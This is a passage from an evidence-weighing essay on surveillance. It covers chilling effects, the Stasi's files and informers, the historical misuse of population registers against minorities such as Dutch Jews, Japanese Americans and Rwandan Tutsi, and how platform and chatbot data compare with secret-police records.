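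Other evidence shows little change. *How we browse* (2021) recorded volunteers' browsing for two weeks. Their activity did not differ significantly between the first week and the second, and only 2 of 31 said they had changed their behaviour. But the researchers were watching in both weeks, so they would have missed a change that began at once and lasted. Volunteers who trust a university also have little reason to hide their browsing from it.

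The effect is probably larger where people expect punishment, but *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) notes that there is very little large-scale research on it. The study found that after the national security law of 2020, Twitter users in Hong Kong became more likely than a comparison group to delete their old posts. They were removing a record of things they had felt free to say at the time.

### The long shadow of informers

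The studies of Wikipedia and Google cover months, but *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines how decades of surveillance affect a society. It studies the informers of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In the 1980s, informers made up about 1% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

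The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or rebellious, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead. Lichter and colleagues instead compared counties on either side of Stasi district borders. The central government decided almost everything, but each Stasi district office organised its own surveillance, so the number of informers could change abruptly at a border where other policies did not. They also predicted each county's informer density from the average for the other counties in its district and used only the predicted part, which removes differences due to unrest in a single town.

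After German reunification, people from places with more informers trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less inclined to vote. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The effects on trust and political interest appeared before the economic ones, as expected if distrust holds an economy back. The estimates were also larger where both sides of a border had belonged to the same province before the war, so older cultural differences are an unlikely explanation.

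No part of East Germany was free of surveillance, so the study could only compare places with more and less of it. It also cannot easily separate the effects of surveillance from those of punishment. When Lichter and colleagues used political arrests as their measure of surveillance, they found similar effects, so the closely watched districts may have been more repressive in general. Informing also involved betraying a personal relationship, which storing data does not. After 1991, East Germans could read their files, and some learned that a friend had reported on them. Such experiences may explain much of the loss of trust in strangers, so the figures do not apply directly to phone records or registers.

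### Is power harmful if nobody uses it?

Nearly all these studies measure changes in behaviour. None of them would detect an effect on a woman whose records an official reads in secret but never uses. Whether she has lost any freedom depends on how freedom is defined.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person uses it. He defines freedom as the absence of domination.

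Andrew Roberts (2015) applied the idea to privacy in *A republican account of the value of privacy*. Someone who learns a great deal about a person gains means of interfering in her choices, for instance by exposing her or refusing her something she needs. If neither she nor her fellow citizens can stop the holder from using those means, she is under the holder's power and therefore less free. This is true even if the holder is decent and she never finds out, because the holder could still choose to interfere. The argument applies only to registers where the people listed cannot control access to their data.

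Defenders of the older view, that only interference takes freedom away, reply that the example works because real masters do interfere. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer developed this reply in essays for *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008). A slave may be able to speak his mind or avoid a beating, but he probably can't do both. His master has therefore already taken away some combinations of actions, and we can explain the slave's loss of freedom by what would probably happen to him. Similarly, a woman loses freedom if she would probably lose a permit for joining a protest. If the chance of losing it is close to zero, Carter and Kramer see almost no loss of freedom.

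The US Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of injury in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013. As Penney recounts, five justices held that people who merely feared surveillance could not sue over it, and called the harm from that fear self-inflicted. Penney offers his Wikipedia data partly as the objective evidence the court found missing.

The two views agree about most real databases, because there is usually some chance that an official who can act without any check will do so. They differ over a minister of excellent character who has unlimited access. To object, Carter and Kramer would need to estimate how likely that minister, or a successor, is to abuse the access. Republicans can object without an estimate, which is a practical advantage because nobody has a good one.

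In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson argues that any force strong enough to prevent domination, including the people acting together, is strong enough to dominate. For example, a parliament that passes a privacy law can repeal it. Oversight also has gaps because, as Rychwalska and colleagues note, nobody can prove to a person that no copy of her data exists. If domination can't be eliminated, it has to be a matter of degree. A sensible measure would be how many people must cooperate to misuse a record, and whether others would notice. By that measure, a file that one official can open alone is much worse than one that requires a judge's signature and leaves a log.

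### "I have nothing to hide"

Many people respond that they have nothing to hide. Daniel Solove's *'I've Got Nothing to Hide' and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007) states a strong form of this objection: everybody has something they would rather keep private, but a few officials or a computer looking for terrorists will not care about it. On this view, the harm to a law-abiding person is slight, and the gain in security may be large.

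The objection that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear is often true for one person on a given day. Most people in most registers are never harmed by being listed, and few of them change how they live. Solove replies that the objection treats privacy as hiding bad things, when much of the harm comes from what organisations do with ordinary facts. They combine harmless details into a revealing picture, use them for a new purpose, or make decisions about someone who can neither see the file nor correct it. He thinks Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of, illustrates this better than Orwell's all-seeing state. People with nothing to hide can also be harmed when a stranger's record is mistakenly attached to their own.

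People with nothing to hide now may have something to hide later because, as Helbing and Balietti warn, what most people do today may become minority behaviour. Many people once thought racial segregation normal, and later generations may judge the food we eat and the working conditions behind the goods we buy as harshly as we now judge segregation. This is a good reason to delete records early, but a weaker reason not to collect them at all. Deletion also has a drawback, because old records help a society hold people responsible for what it used to tolerate.

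People whom officials never trouble still have an interest in other people's privacy, because they vote after debates in which others may have kept quiet. Wulf Loh, a philosopher writing for the LSE Business Review, argues that surveillance is especially likely to silence already marginal groups, which leaves the public with a one-sided account of its own affairs. In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who held back unpopular opinions were also those who approved of the monitoring, so people who see no problem with surveillance may be wrong about how it affects their own behaviour.

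When some people share their data, others can lose the choice to keep theirs private. Helbing and Balietti give the example of drivers who let an insurer track their cars in return for a lower premium. The most careful drivers accept first. The insurer then has reason to charge the remaining drivers more, so the next most careful accept too. Eventually the insurer treats any driver who refuses as a bad risk, and drivers who value privacy have to pay extra for it even if they have nothing to hide.

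## When have personal records been used against minorities?

Personal records have done the most harm when states used them to expel, intern or kill a whole group of people. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, list ten cases in which population data helped such a campaign, or in which officials tried to extend a data system that would very probably have helped one. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust. The most cited is the Netherlands, which had a careful population register before the Germans arrived. About 75% of Dutch Jews died, compared with about 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. The occupiers certainly used Dutch records, but historians disagree about how many more people would have survived without them.

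### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities kept population registers under uniform rules from 1850. From 1938 every resident had a separate card, and people had to report each change of address. H. W. Methorst, director of the Central Bureau of Statistics, wrote that year that the system would follow a person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal work and help social research. The cards also showed whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation.

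After invading the Netherlands in May 1940, the Germans wanted a list of all Jews by name. They first planned to compile it from the municipal cards, according to Tammes (2009) in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, a study of how much registration mattered to the killing of Jews. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who headed the inspectorate of population registers, advised against this. The cards showed membership of a congregation, but the Nazi definition was based on Jewish grandparents, and tracing everyone's ancestry through older records would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers therefore ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local mayor.

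About 160,800 people registered, and the Germans classed 140,001 of them as full Jews. Very few refused. Many assumed that officials could easily find the same facts in government or congregation records, and that neighbours and colleagues knew anyway. The old register made refusal look pointless, and so helped to fill the new one even though nobody copied it.

Lentz's office checked the forms and sent queries to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them. No municipality sabotaged the work. Clerks then marked a J on the municipal card of each person classed as a full Jew and put a clip on top so that they could find the card at a glance.

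Lentz also designed a new identity card. The Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* explains that before the war, Dutch people could choose whether to carry papers. According to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, from April 1941 everyone aged 15 or over had to have a card with a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Three watermarks made the card hard to forge, as the Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection's *Dutch ID Card (Persoonsbewijs) of J. Horsman, Developed by J.L. Lentz* notes.

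The trains to the death camps began in July 1942. That spring and summer, the authorities had told municipalities to supply new lists of their Jewish residents with exact addresses, because those on the 1941 forms were out of date. Most of the people deported either received a summons at their registered address or were at home when the police came for them.

In one case the data clearly put people in danger. Jews married to non-Jews were exempt from deportation, and 18,886 people had claimed such a marriage on their forms in 1941. When Lentz's office counted the forms, the number looked too high, so the occupiers made them declare their marriages again. By the end of November 1942 only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes thinks that without the count, thousands more Jews might have qualified for the exemption.

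### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

A resistance group that forged identity cards decided to destroy Amsterdam's population register because comparing a card with the register would expose a forgery that could pass an inspection in the street, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members dressed as police officers overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured a flammable liquid over the papers and set off explosives.

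Only 15% of the data was completely lost, but the archive was unusable for a long time, and civil servants in contact with the resistance used the disorder to insert false entries. An informer betrayed the group, and on 2 July the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers.

The attack is good evidence that the people who knew most about hiding considered the register a serious threat. It is weaker evidence of how many deaths the register caused, since by that spring most of the Dutch Jews who would die in the war had already been deported. A British air raid destroyed most of the original registration forms even later, in April 1944.

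### Did registration raise the death rate?

The Dutch historian Hans Blom considered the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy decisive, above all its almost complete population register and its identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that the refugees had avoided registering. But about 14,500 German Jews did register. In Amsterdam, German Jews held important posts on the Jewish Council that the occupiers had set up, but elsewhere registered German Jews survived no more often than Dutch Jews.

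Tammes tested the idea by comparing 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. If registration was essential, few Jews should have died where nobody registered them. Denmark fits this prediction. The Germans raided the Jewish community's offices for names and addresses but found little, because its board had moved the papers to public archives. A warning then leaked, and boats took about 7,200 of Denmark's 8,000 Jews to Sweden.

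Elsewhere the prediction is badly wrong. In the other three territories without registration, at least 90% of the Jews died. In much of eastern Europe, mobile killing units shot people in or near their home towns, and local police and residents pointed out who was Jewish. Where registration came before the deportations, the share of Jews who died ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian occupation. The Bulgarian authorities registered the Jews in both places but deported only those from the occupied territories. One survivor from the region recalled that registration was unnecessary because everybody knew who was Jewish.

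Tammes concludes that registration by itself had no significant effect. His comparison shows that mass murder did not require registration, but it is a poor test of whether registration helped. The Germans tended to skip registration where they could kill without it, so the killers often had the most local help in the places without lists. Lists should matter most where neighbours were unwilling to point people out, and a simple comparison of death rates cannot separate those places from the rest.

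Comparing Dutch towns avoids part of this problem, because they were all under the same occupation. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, Croes (2006) reports how he and Tammes used record linkage to match surviving registration lists from 306 municipalities, with 126,619 names, against a memorial book of the dead. They matched people by date of birth and the first two letters of each name. A single error in these details could make a victim look like a survivor, which may be why they found a survival rate of 29.6%, above the best national estimate of 27.1%.

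Survival rates varied widely. In Enschede, 52% of Jews survived, but in Winterswijk, which came under the same regional office of the German security police, only 19% did. Among the provinces, Drenthe had the lowest rate (20%) and Zeeland the highest (56%), although officials in Zeeland had begun listing Jews in June 1940, before any order to do so. Zeeland's figure is based on only 174 people, but the variation across the country is far too large to be due to chance.

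Registration could have lowered Jewish survival throughout the Netherlands, even though every town registered its Jews in the same way. Croes argues from this uniformity that registration cannot explain why survival was so low. But the uniformity only rules out registration as an explanation for differences between towns, such as why survival was lower in Winterswijk than in Enschede. Measuring its effect on survival overall would require similar towns without a register, and the Netherlands had none.

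### Occupation, policing and the chance to hide

The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller wrote *General Introduction Part II* for an online course by EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives. They explain the gap between the three countries with little reference to registers. The table uses their figures.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in the country | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
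| Share who died | about 75% | about 40% | about 25% |
| Who governed | Civilian administration run by Nazis | German army | German army in the north, French government at Vichy in the south |
| Share of all Jews caught by the country's own regular police | 19% | 7% | about 15% |
| Organised hiding networks | From May 1943 | From autumn 1942 | From autumn 1942 |

The occupation administration in the Netherlands answered directly to Hitler, and its police could organise deportations almost freely. The German generals in Belgium were equally willing to deport foreign Jews, but they worried about unrest and spared the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship until September 1943. In France, the Vichy government's police arrested large numbers of foreign Jews in the summer of 1942. That autumn, after protests by church leaders and pressure from the United States, the government refused to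 continue the mass arrests.

Griffioen and Zeller attribute about a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium to the Dutch regular police, which the Germans had centralised and put under their command. The difference between 19% and 7% is about a third of the 35-point gap in death rates. But the French police caught nearly as large a share of the country's Jews as the Dutch police did, although the French figure includes some who died in French internment camps. Police cooperation led to the most deaths in places that no longer had a government able to end it.

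Jews in the Netherlands also got the chance to hide later than those in Belgium and France. In those two countries, the Germans began conscripting ordinary men for factory work in Germany in autumn 1942, and the networks that formed to hide these men could shelter Jews as well. In the Netherlands such networks spread only after the strikes of April and May 1943. Griffioen and Zeller explain in *The Netherlands* that the German police meanwhile issued tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and later withdrew them group by group. The exemptions gave people a reason to stay at their registered addresses, where the police found them.

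Croes doubts that exemptions mattered that much, because most went to people in Amsterdam and survival was also low in towns with few exemptions. He thinks the hunt for people in hiding mattered more. He estimates that at least 28,000 Dutch Jews hid and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, about 30,000 hid and at most 8,240 were caught. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch figure for those caught is too high, because it includes people punished for other offences, such as breaking the curfew. They estimate that about a third of those in hiding were caught.

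Even on Croes's figures, the hunt for hidden Jews explains little of the difference in survival between the two countries. If hidden Jews in the Netherlands had been caught at the Belgian rate of about 27%, some 4,300 more people would have survived, or about 3% of the country's Jewish population. The share of Jews who hid differed much more, at about 45% in Belgium and about 20% in the Netherlands.

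The hunt for Jews explains more of the differences in survival within the Netherlands. In the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish residents, Croes and Tammes found that survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German, and higher where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity. Neither a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch Nazi party made a significant difference.

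Limburg, in the Catholic south, was one of the safer provinces. According to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014), the amateur historian Herman van Rens and his wife, Annelies, collected lists of Jews from dozens of municipal archives and found that twice as many had hidden in Limburg as historians had assumed. The Forward's *For Some Dutch Jews, Limburg Province Was Refuge* reports that about 10% of those in hiding were caught, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate.

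Address lists probably made it easy to collect people who stayed at home, and the identity card probably discouraged hiding, because anyone in hiding needed a forgery that matched the register. The address lists cannot explain much of the gap between Dutch and Belgian death rates, because Belgian officials also kept a separate card file of Jews. Antwerp hired forty extra clerks to update its file every day. The Dutch identity card and the general register behind it are more plausible causes of the gap, but nobody has measured their effect. The Dutch death rate is therefore evidence of what an occupier did with a good register, but it does not show how many deaths the register caused.

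### Police lists of homosexual men

German police had kept lists of men they suspected of homosexuality since the late nineteenth century. Sex between men was a crime under Paragraph 175 of the penal code, and the Berlin police used their files mainly to investigate offences and blackmail. In the 1920s the city tolerated many gay bars and magazines, so a man on the list might have lived undisturbed for years.

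In October 1934 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, ordered police forces across Germany to send in lists of men known to have been homosexually active. The regime made Paragraph 175, the law against sex between men, much harsher in 1935, and the next year it set up a central office in Berlin that built its own card index. The police arrested about 100,000 men under the Nazis, and courts convicted about half of them. The regime sent between 5,000 and 15,000 to concentration camps, where many died.

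The Gestapo's order shows clearly that it wanted the old lists. It is unknown how many arrests began with them, because the police also relied on denunciations and forced arrested men to name their partners. The lists gave the police a starting point, and each interrogation could add more names.

### Census data on Japanese Americans

In early 1942 the US army prepared to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The Census Bureau had asked about race in 1940 to describe the population, and the answers were confidential by law. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Bureau published its first special tables on Japanese Americans. It then gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small districts and maps showing how many lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help.

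Seltzer and Anderson call such figures mesodata, statistics for areas so small that they can guide an operation on the ground. The Amsterdam authorities had drawn a similar map, with dots for Jewish residents. Neither map contained a name, so removing names does not protect a minority if the figures show which streets its members live in. Helbing and Balietti's proposal to release only coarse statistics would guard against this if officials could not ask for more detailed ones in an emergency.

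In 2001, Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that the Bureau had also released individual records. In 2007 they reported that it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C., in August 1943. The disclosure was legal because Congress, following democratic procedure, had suspended the promise of confidentiality in March 1942. But the people concerned could not have known about the disclosure, and it did not become public for more than sixty years.

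The US army interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens. Census figures helped it plan, but it didn't need a list of names because it put up notices ordering people to report, and nearly all did. The data probably made the removal faster and more orderly, but the government would very likely have carried it out anyway.

### Ethnicity on Rwandan identity cards

In the 1930s, Belgium's colonial administration in Rwanda registered each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, making rather fluid categories fixed. It wanted to favour the Tutsi minority, whom it considered racially superior. In 1959 the Belgians switched their support to the Hutu majority, but the registers and identity cards stayed in use, and the independent government kept them after 1962. Local offices sent monthly reports and annual lists of residents to the capital, all classified by ethnicity.

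During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu militias and soldiers killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about a hundred days. At roadblocks they demanded identity cards and usually killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Survivors and other witnesses have described this many times, so the evidence for the use of the cards is strong. The evidence for the use of the registers is weaker. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organisers used them to plan and carry out killings, but that nobody has yet described the registers' role in detail.

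The cards probably mattered most on roads and in towns, where the killers did not know their victims. In the villages, neighbours usually knew who was Tutsi. Leaving ethnicity off the cards would not have protected everyone, because militias also killed people who had no card or who looked Tutsi to them. The government had announced in 1990 that it would remove ethnicity from the cards, but it never did.

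### Xinjiang's policing platform

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities that collected the records also misused them. From about 2016, police built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Its main targets are the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. With the help of a security company, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform and described it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app prompted officers to record details from blood type to electricity use, and it flagged 36 types of people, including those who avoided using the front door or seldom socialised with neighbours.

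The app shows what information officials wanted, and leaked government documents published in November 2019 show what happened to some of the people flagged. According to one bulletin, the platform produced the names of 24,412 people labelled suspicious in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained another 706. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the platform had flagged many of them for lawful behaviour.

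This is unusually direct evidence, because the government's own documents connect the data to the detentions. The data influenced whom local officials chose to detain, and let them pick out people for habits that no ordinary register records. The platform probably did not determine how many people the government detained, because officials were under pressure to fill the camps and might have found other reasons to detain people.

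### The biometric files left in Kabul

The United States and its allies spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in Afghanistan to identify insurgents and prevent fraud. One Afghan government system, set up to stop commanders from collecting wages for nonexistent soldiers, held about half a million records on members of the army and police. These included the names of each recruit's relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of ministries that ran such systems and reportedly captured some portable scanners.

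How the Taliban used the data is disputed. The US Defense Department said it had taken steps to keep sensitive data from them. In 2022 Human Rights Watch published accounts suggesting that the Taliban were using biometric checks, including a former commander's statement that his captors had scanned his fingerprints and irises. By mid-2023 the United Nations mission had documented more than 200 killings of former officials and members of the security forces. But the killers could have found these people through neighbours, informers or paper files, and no public evidence links a particular killing to a match in a database. Former soldiers and police officers have good reason to be afraid, but the evidence that the data was used against them is much weaker than the evidence in the Xinjiang documents.

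### What the cases have in common

In four of the six cases, the people who collected the data had lost power before the worst misuse. Dutch clerks, the Berlin police, Belgian colonial officials and the Afghan government's payroll staff all left files that others later used, although nobody has proved that the Afghan files were misused. In the United States and Xinjiang, the same government collected the data and used them against the people they described.

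Such data can be hard to delete. In April 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in all population cards marked with a J for destruction. But many towns had kept copies of the lists they had made for the Germans, and these copies made Croes and Tammes's study possible sixty years later.

A few facts were usually enough to identify people. The Dutch police needed a name, an address and the letter J, and a Rwandan militiaman needed one word on an identity card. Seltzer and Anderson also describe an Arizona reservation where, in 1884, the US authorities made Apache men wear numbered brass tags that matched a written register. An officer looking for deer poachers could walk down a line of men and read their tags. Lentz rented a Hollerith machine, which sorted and counted punched cards, but most of the work in the Netherlands was done with paper and typewriters. Computers made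 more difference to finding people by their behaviour, as in Xinjiang, than to finding members of a group that was already listed.

In the twentieth-century cases, Seltzer and Anderson found that career ambition and professional zeal were more decisive than ideology, patriotism or fear in leading officials to help. Lentz, for example, had wanted a perfect population register long before the Germans arrived. Misuse is therefore more likely than if it required many committed racists, because most large offices employ somebody who is proud of the system and eager to show what it can do.

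### The registers that never made the list

Researchers found these cases by starting from atrocities and looking for records, so the cases cannot show how dangerous registers are in general. Suppose ten states have turned a register against a minority. Registers are extremely dangerous if only twelve states ever kept one, but if 150 did, about 7% misused it, and the list of ten cases would be the same. Seltzer and Anderson warn that their cases are not necessarily representative, and several present-day democracies have kept central registers for decades without appearing on any such list.

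The cases are also not independent. Six of the ten arose from the same war and the same regime, so they provide less information than six separate misuses would. An estimate of yearly risk that treated them as separate would count one catastrophe several times. On the other hand, the count may miss misuse that governments kept secret. If the letters about the 79 people in Washington had been thrown away, the Census Bureau could still be denying that it ever released a name.

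A fairer study would select registers without regard to how they were later used. It could take every country that had a national register in 1950, note which registers recorded religion or ethnicity, and follow all the countries to the present. It would also need to include countries without registers, because governments have persecuted minorities without using lists. Tammes's comparison of 21 territories comes closest to this, but it covers only a few years of war, and all the territories were under German control or allied with Germany.

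## Do large platforms know more than secret services did?

Helbing and Balietti claimed that the internet holds more sensitive information, on more people, than any totalitarian secret service ever had. The Globalist's *Digital Fascism Rising* (2017) claims instead that secret services and big data companies have much more data about us than totalitarian states needed. That is almost certainly true, but it proves little, because the occupiers of the Netherlands needed only a few facts. Helbing and Balietti's claim is more interesting, and it can be tested against the records of the East German Stasi. Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices in the winter of 1989–90, before its staff could destroy most of the files, and archivists have been sorting and counting them since.

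### What the Stasi left behind

The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of records, including 12 kilometres of index cards, according to its *About the Archives*. The Stasi had archived about 51 kilometres of these, and the other 60 came from offices where its staff were still using them. A German fact sheet from the archive puts the total at some 887 million sheets.

Other sources give higher figures. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, gives 518,000 feet, or 158 kilometres, but this includes 47 kilometres for documents on microfiche. Without them, his figure is also 111 kilometres. An article on the blog of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives 200 kilometres without explaining the figure.

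The Stasi archive has about 41 million index cards, but they come from some 5,700 separate indexes, and one person could have cards in several. The central name index is a better guide to how many people the Stasi took an interest in. According to Jedlitschka, it covers six million people, about one million of them West Germans. East Germany had 16.4 million inhabitants in 1989.

These numbers are probably the source of the common claims that the Stasi kept files on a quarter of the population (Mozilla) or watched one person in three (Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like the Stasi*, 2026). Both claims exaggerate how many people it watched closely. The index grew over forty years, so it presumably includes many people who had died or left. Some people were listed only because they had gone through a routine security check or because the Stasi had once tried to recruit them. The Stasi Records Archive's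 *Access for Private Individuals* warns applicants that archivists often find nothing on a person except a card.

The Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. In 1989 the Stasi also ran about 189,000 unofficial informants, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. A lower figure of 173,000 counts only those who worked for the domestic units. Most of the others reported to the foreign intelligence service, although most of these also lived in East Germany. About 620,000 people informed for the Stasi at some time between 1950 and 1989.

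### From a name to a case file

The Stasi Records Archive's *and this was a reason for imprisonment* follows the case of Rocco Schettler, a teenager from Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz), through the Stasi's indexes. An officer checking whether the Stasi had anything on him would have sent a request to Department XII, which kept the central indexes. A clerk there would then have looked for his card in the name index, called F 16 after its form number. In Berlin, clerks sorted this index by sound so they could find even a misheard name.

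Schettler's card listed his full name, date of birth, identity number, nationality and address. The registration number at the top right, XIV 1130/81, was made up of a code for the district, a serial number and the year. The clerk then looked up this number in the case index, F 22, where another card listed the type of case, the suspected offence ("anti-state agitation"), the officer in charge and a code name, "Kleber", which means glue. After the case closed, clerks added an archive number that led to the file on the shelf.

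The F 22 card did not mention Schettler, and the F 16 card did not show what he was suspected of, so anyone who saw only one of them could not connect him with the case. The Stasi separated this information to protect itself. It feared traitors in its own ranks and wanted its employees to know only what they needed for their work. Helbing and Balietti later proposed a similar separation to protect the people described in the data.

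### How well the files worked

An index sorted by name is of little use for finding out who did something. From October 1980, Schettler and his friend Enrico Seewald secretly distributed more than 400 leaflets calling for freedom of expression and other rights. The Stasi began looking for them the next day. It questioned people near the places where the leaflets had appeared, analysed the typeface, and eventually told every unit in the district to re-examine its information on suspected opponents. It did not arrest the two until November 1981, and the surviving files do not show how it identified them. A court sentenced Schettler to four and a half years in prison and Seewald to five. West Germany paid for their release after they had served nearly half of their sentences.

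The files also contained many mistakes. Stasi typists misspelled names and got birth dates wrong, and a search of the central index could miss what another department knew. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, a central check in a 1985 case found nothing on a man who was in another department's index. The Stasi later turned the case into a training film.

Computers helped the Stasi only a little. Its main database went into operation in 1981 and held records on 1.32 million people by November 1989, but officers relied on cards and paper to the end. The police had a more complete database, which from 1984 covered every registered resident, with more than 60 fields for each, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. It recorded addresses, applications to leave the country, travel bans and contacts with foreigners, and the Stasi had full access from the start. The Stasi therefore had basic data on every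 registered resident, but detailed files on far fewer people.

The Stasi found it much harder to learn what people said to one another. All post passed through hidden checkpoints in the main sorting offices, where Stasi officers in postal uniforms picked out suspicious letters, steamed them open, copied them and usually sent them on. They also kept an index of who wrote to whom. This work occupied 2,192 officers in 1989. Wiretaps caught few private conversations because, as Jedlitschka notes, ordinary East Germans had no telephone.

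Historians and journalists disagree about how useful the Stasi's surveillance was. The Mozilla article calls it an incredible waste, with agents sitting in cars all night to note when a student's lights went on and off. Jedlitschka disagrees with the view that the Stasi was overwhelmed by its own data. He thinks its information system worked extremely well until the end, and that the ageing party leaders failed to act on the reports. Both could be right, since the system could have worked efficiently even if much of the information in it was trivial.

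### What a platform holds on one user

In 2011 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used his right under European law to ask Facebook for a copy of his data. He received a 1,222-page PDF containing messages he thought he had deleted, invitations he had declined and the names of people he had removed as friends. His file was longer than many Stasi files on individuals, which ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes, although nobody at Facebook had any particular interest in him.

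Users can now download much of this data themselves, and the export also shows what other companies have sent. In January 2024, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports analysed the Facebook exports of 709 volunteers. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Facebook data about each volunteer, such as visits to a website or purchases in a shop. The volunteers may not have been typical users.

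Google's privacy policy lists the data the company can collect about users, including their searches, the videos they watch, their purchases, the people they communicate with, and their activity on other websites that use Google's services. Google also stores the emails, photos and documents that users keep on its services, and can work out a phone's location from satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts.

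No platform has a full record of a person's life, since someone may search with Google, shop at Amazon and talk to friends on WhatsApp. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, cannot read WhatsApp messages because the users' phones encrypt them. It can still record who writes to whom, much as the Stasi's postal index did. Platforms can also reduce the data they hold, as Google has been doing by moving people's detailed location history from its own servers to their phones.

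Chatbots have added a new kind of record. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But people were then sending about 18 billion messages a week, so this share came to some 340 million.

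A search for "divorce lawyer" suggests that someone's marriage may be in trouble, or that they are helping a friend. In a conversation with a chatbot, the same person may explain what went wrong, what they are afraid of and what they have not told their spouse. The Stasi could usually learn such things only from an informant, a letter or a hidden microphone. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most countries, although it promises to leave out topics such as religion, health and sexual orientation.

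### Guessing what people have not disclosed

Platforms can also infer facts that users never entered. The best-known evidence dates from 2013, when Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 each, for *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They reduced the table of who liked what to 100 underlying patterns, fitted a statistical model to nine tenths of the volunteers, and used it to predict the traits of the rest.

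In pairs of one gay and one straight man, the model gave the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It did about as well at telling Democrats from Republicans (85%) and Christians from Muslims (82%). Few of these guesses relied on obvious clues, since fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups.

The 88% is how often the model picked out the gay man from a pair of one gay and one straight man, not the share of men it classified correctly. In a real population, gay men are a small minority. About 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay, based on their profiles. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a list long enough to include half of the gay men would also include about 5% of the straight men. Among 100,000 men, that makes about 2,150 gay men and 4,600 straight ones, so two thirds of the list would be wrong. Such a list would still be useful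 to an advertiser, but a police force that treated it as evidence would mostly be harassing men it had misidentified.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model's judgments of people's personalities with those of their friends. The study drew on 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality questionnaire. The model's predictions from their Facebook likes had a correlation of 0.56 with their own answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgments. With about 300 likes, the model was as accurate as a husband or wife.

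The press often overstated this result by reporting that a computer knows people better than their spouses do. A correlation of 0.56 explains only about 31% of the variation between people. The friends answered just ten questions, and the study measured accuracy against what people said about themselves. A spouse also knows many things that personality tests don't cover, such as where someone would hide.

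The guesses that platforms use are rougher. In a Pew Research Center survey of American Facebook users, published in 2019, 27% of those who looked at the advertising categories Facebook had assigned them said the categories did not describe them accurately.

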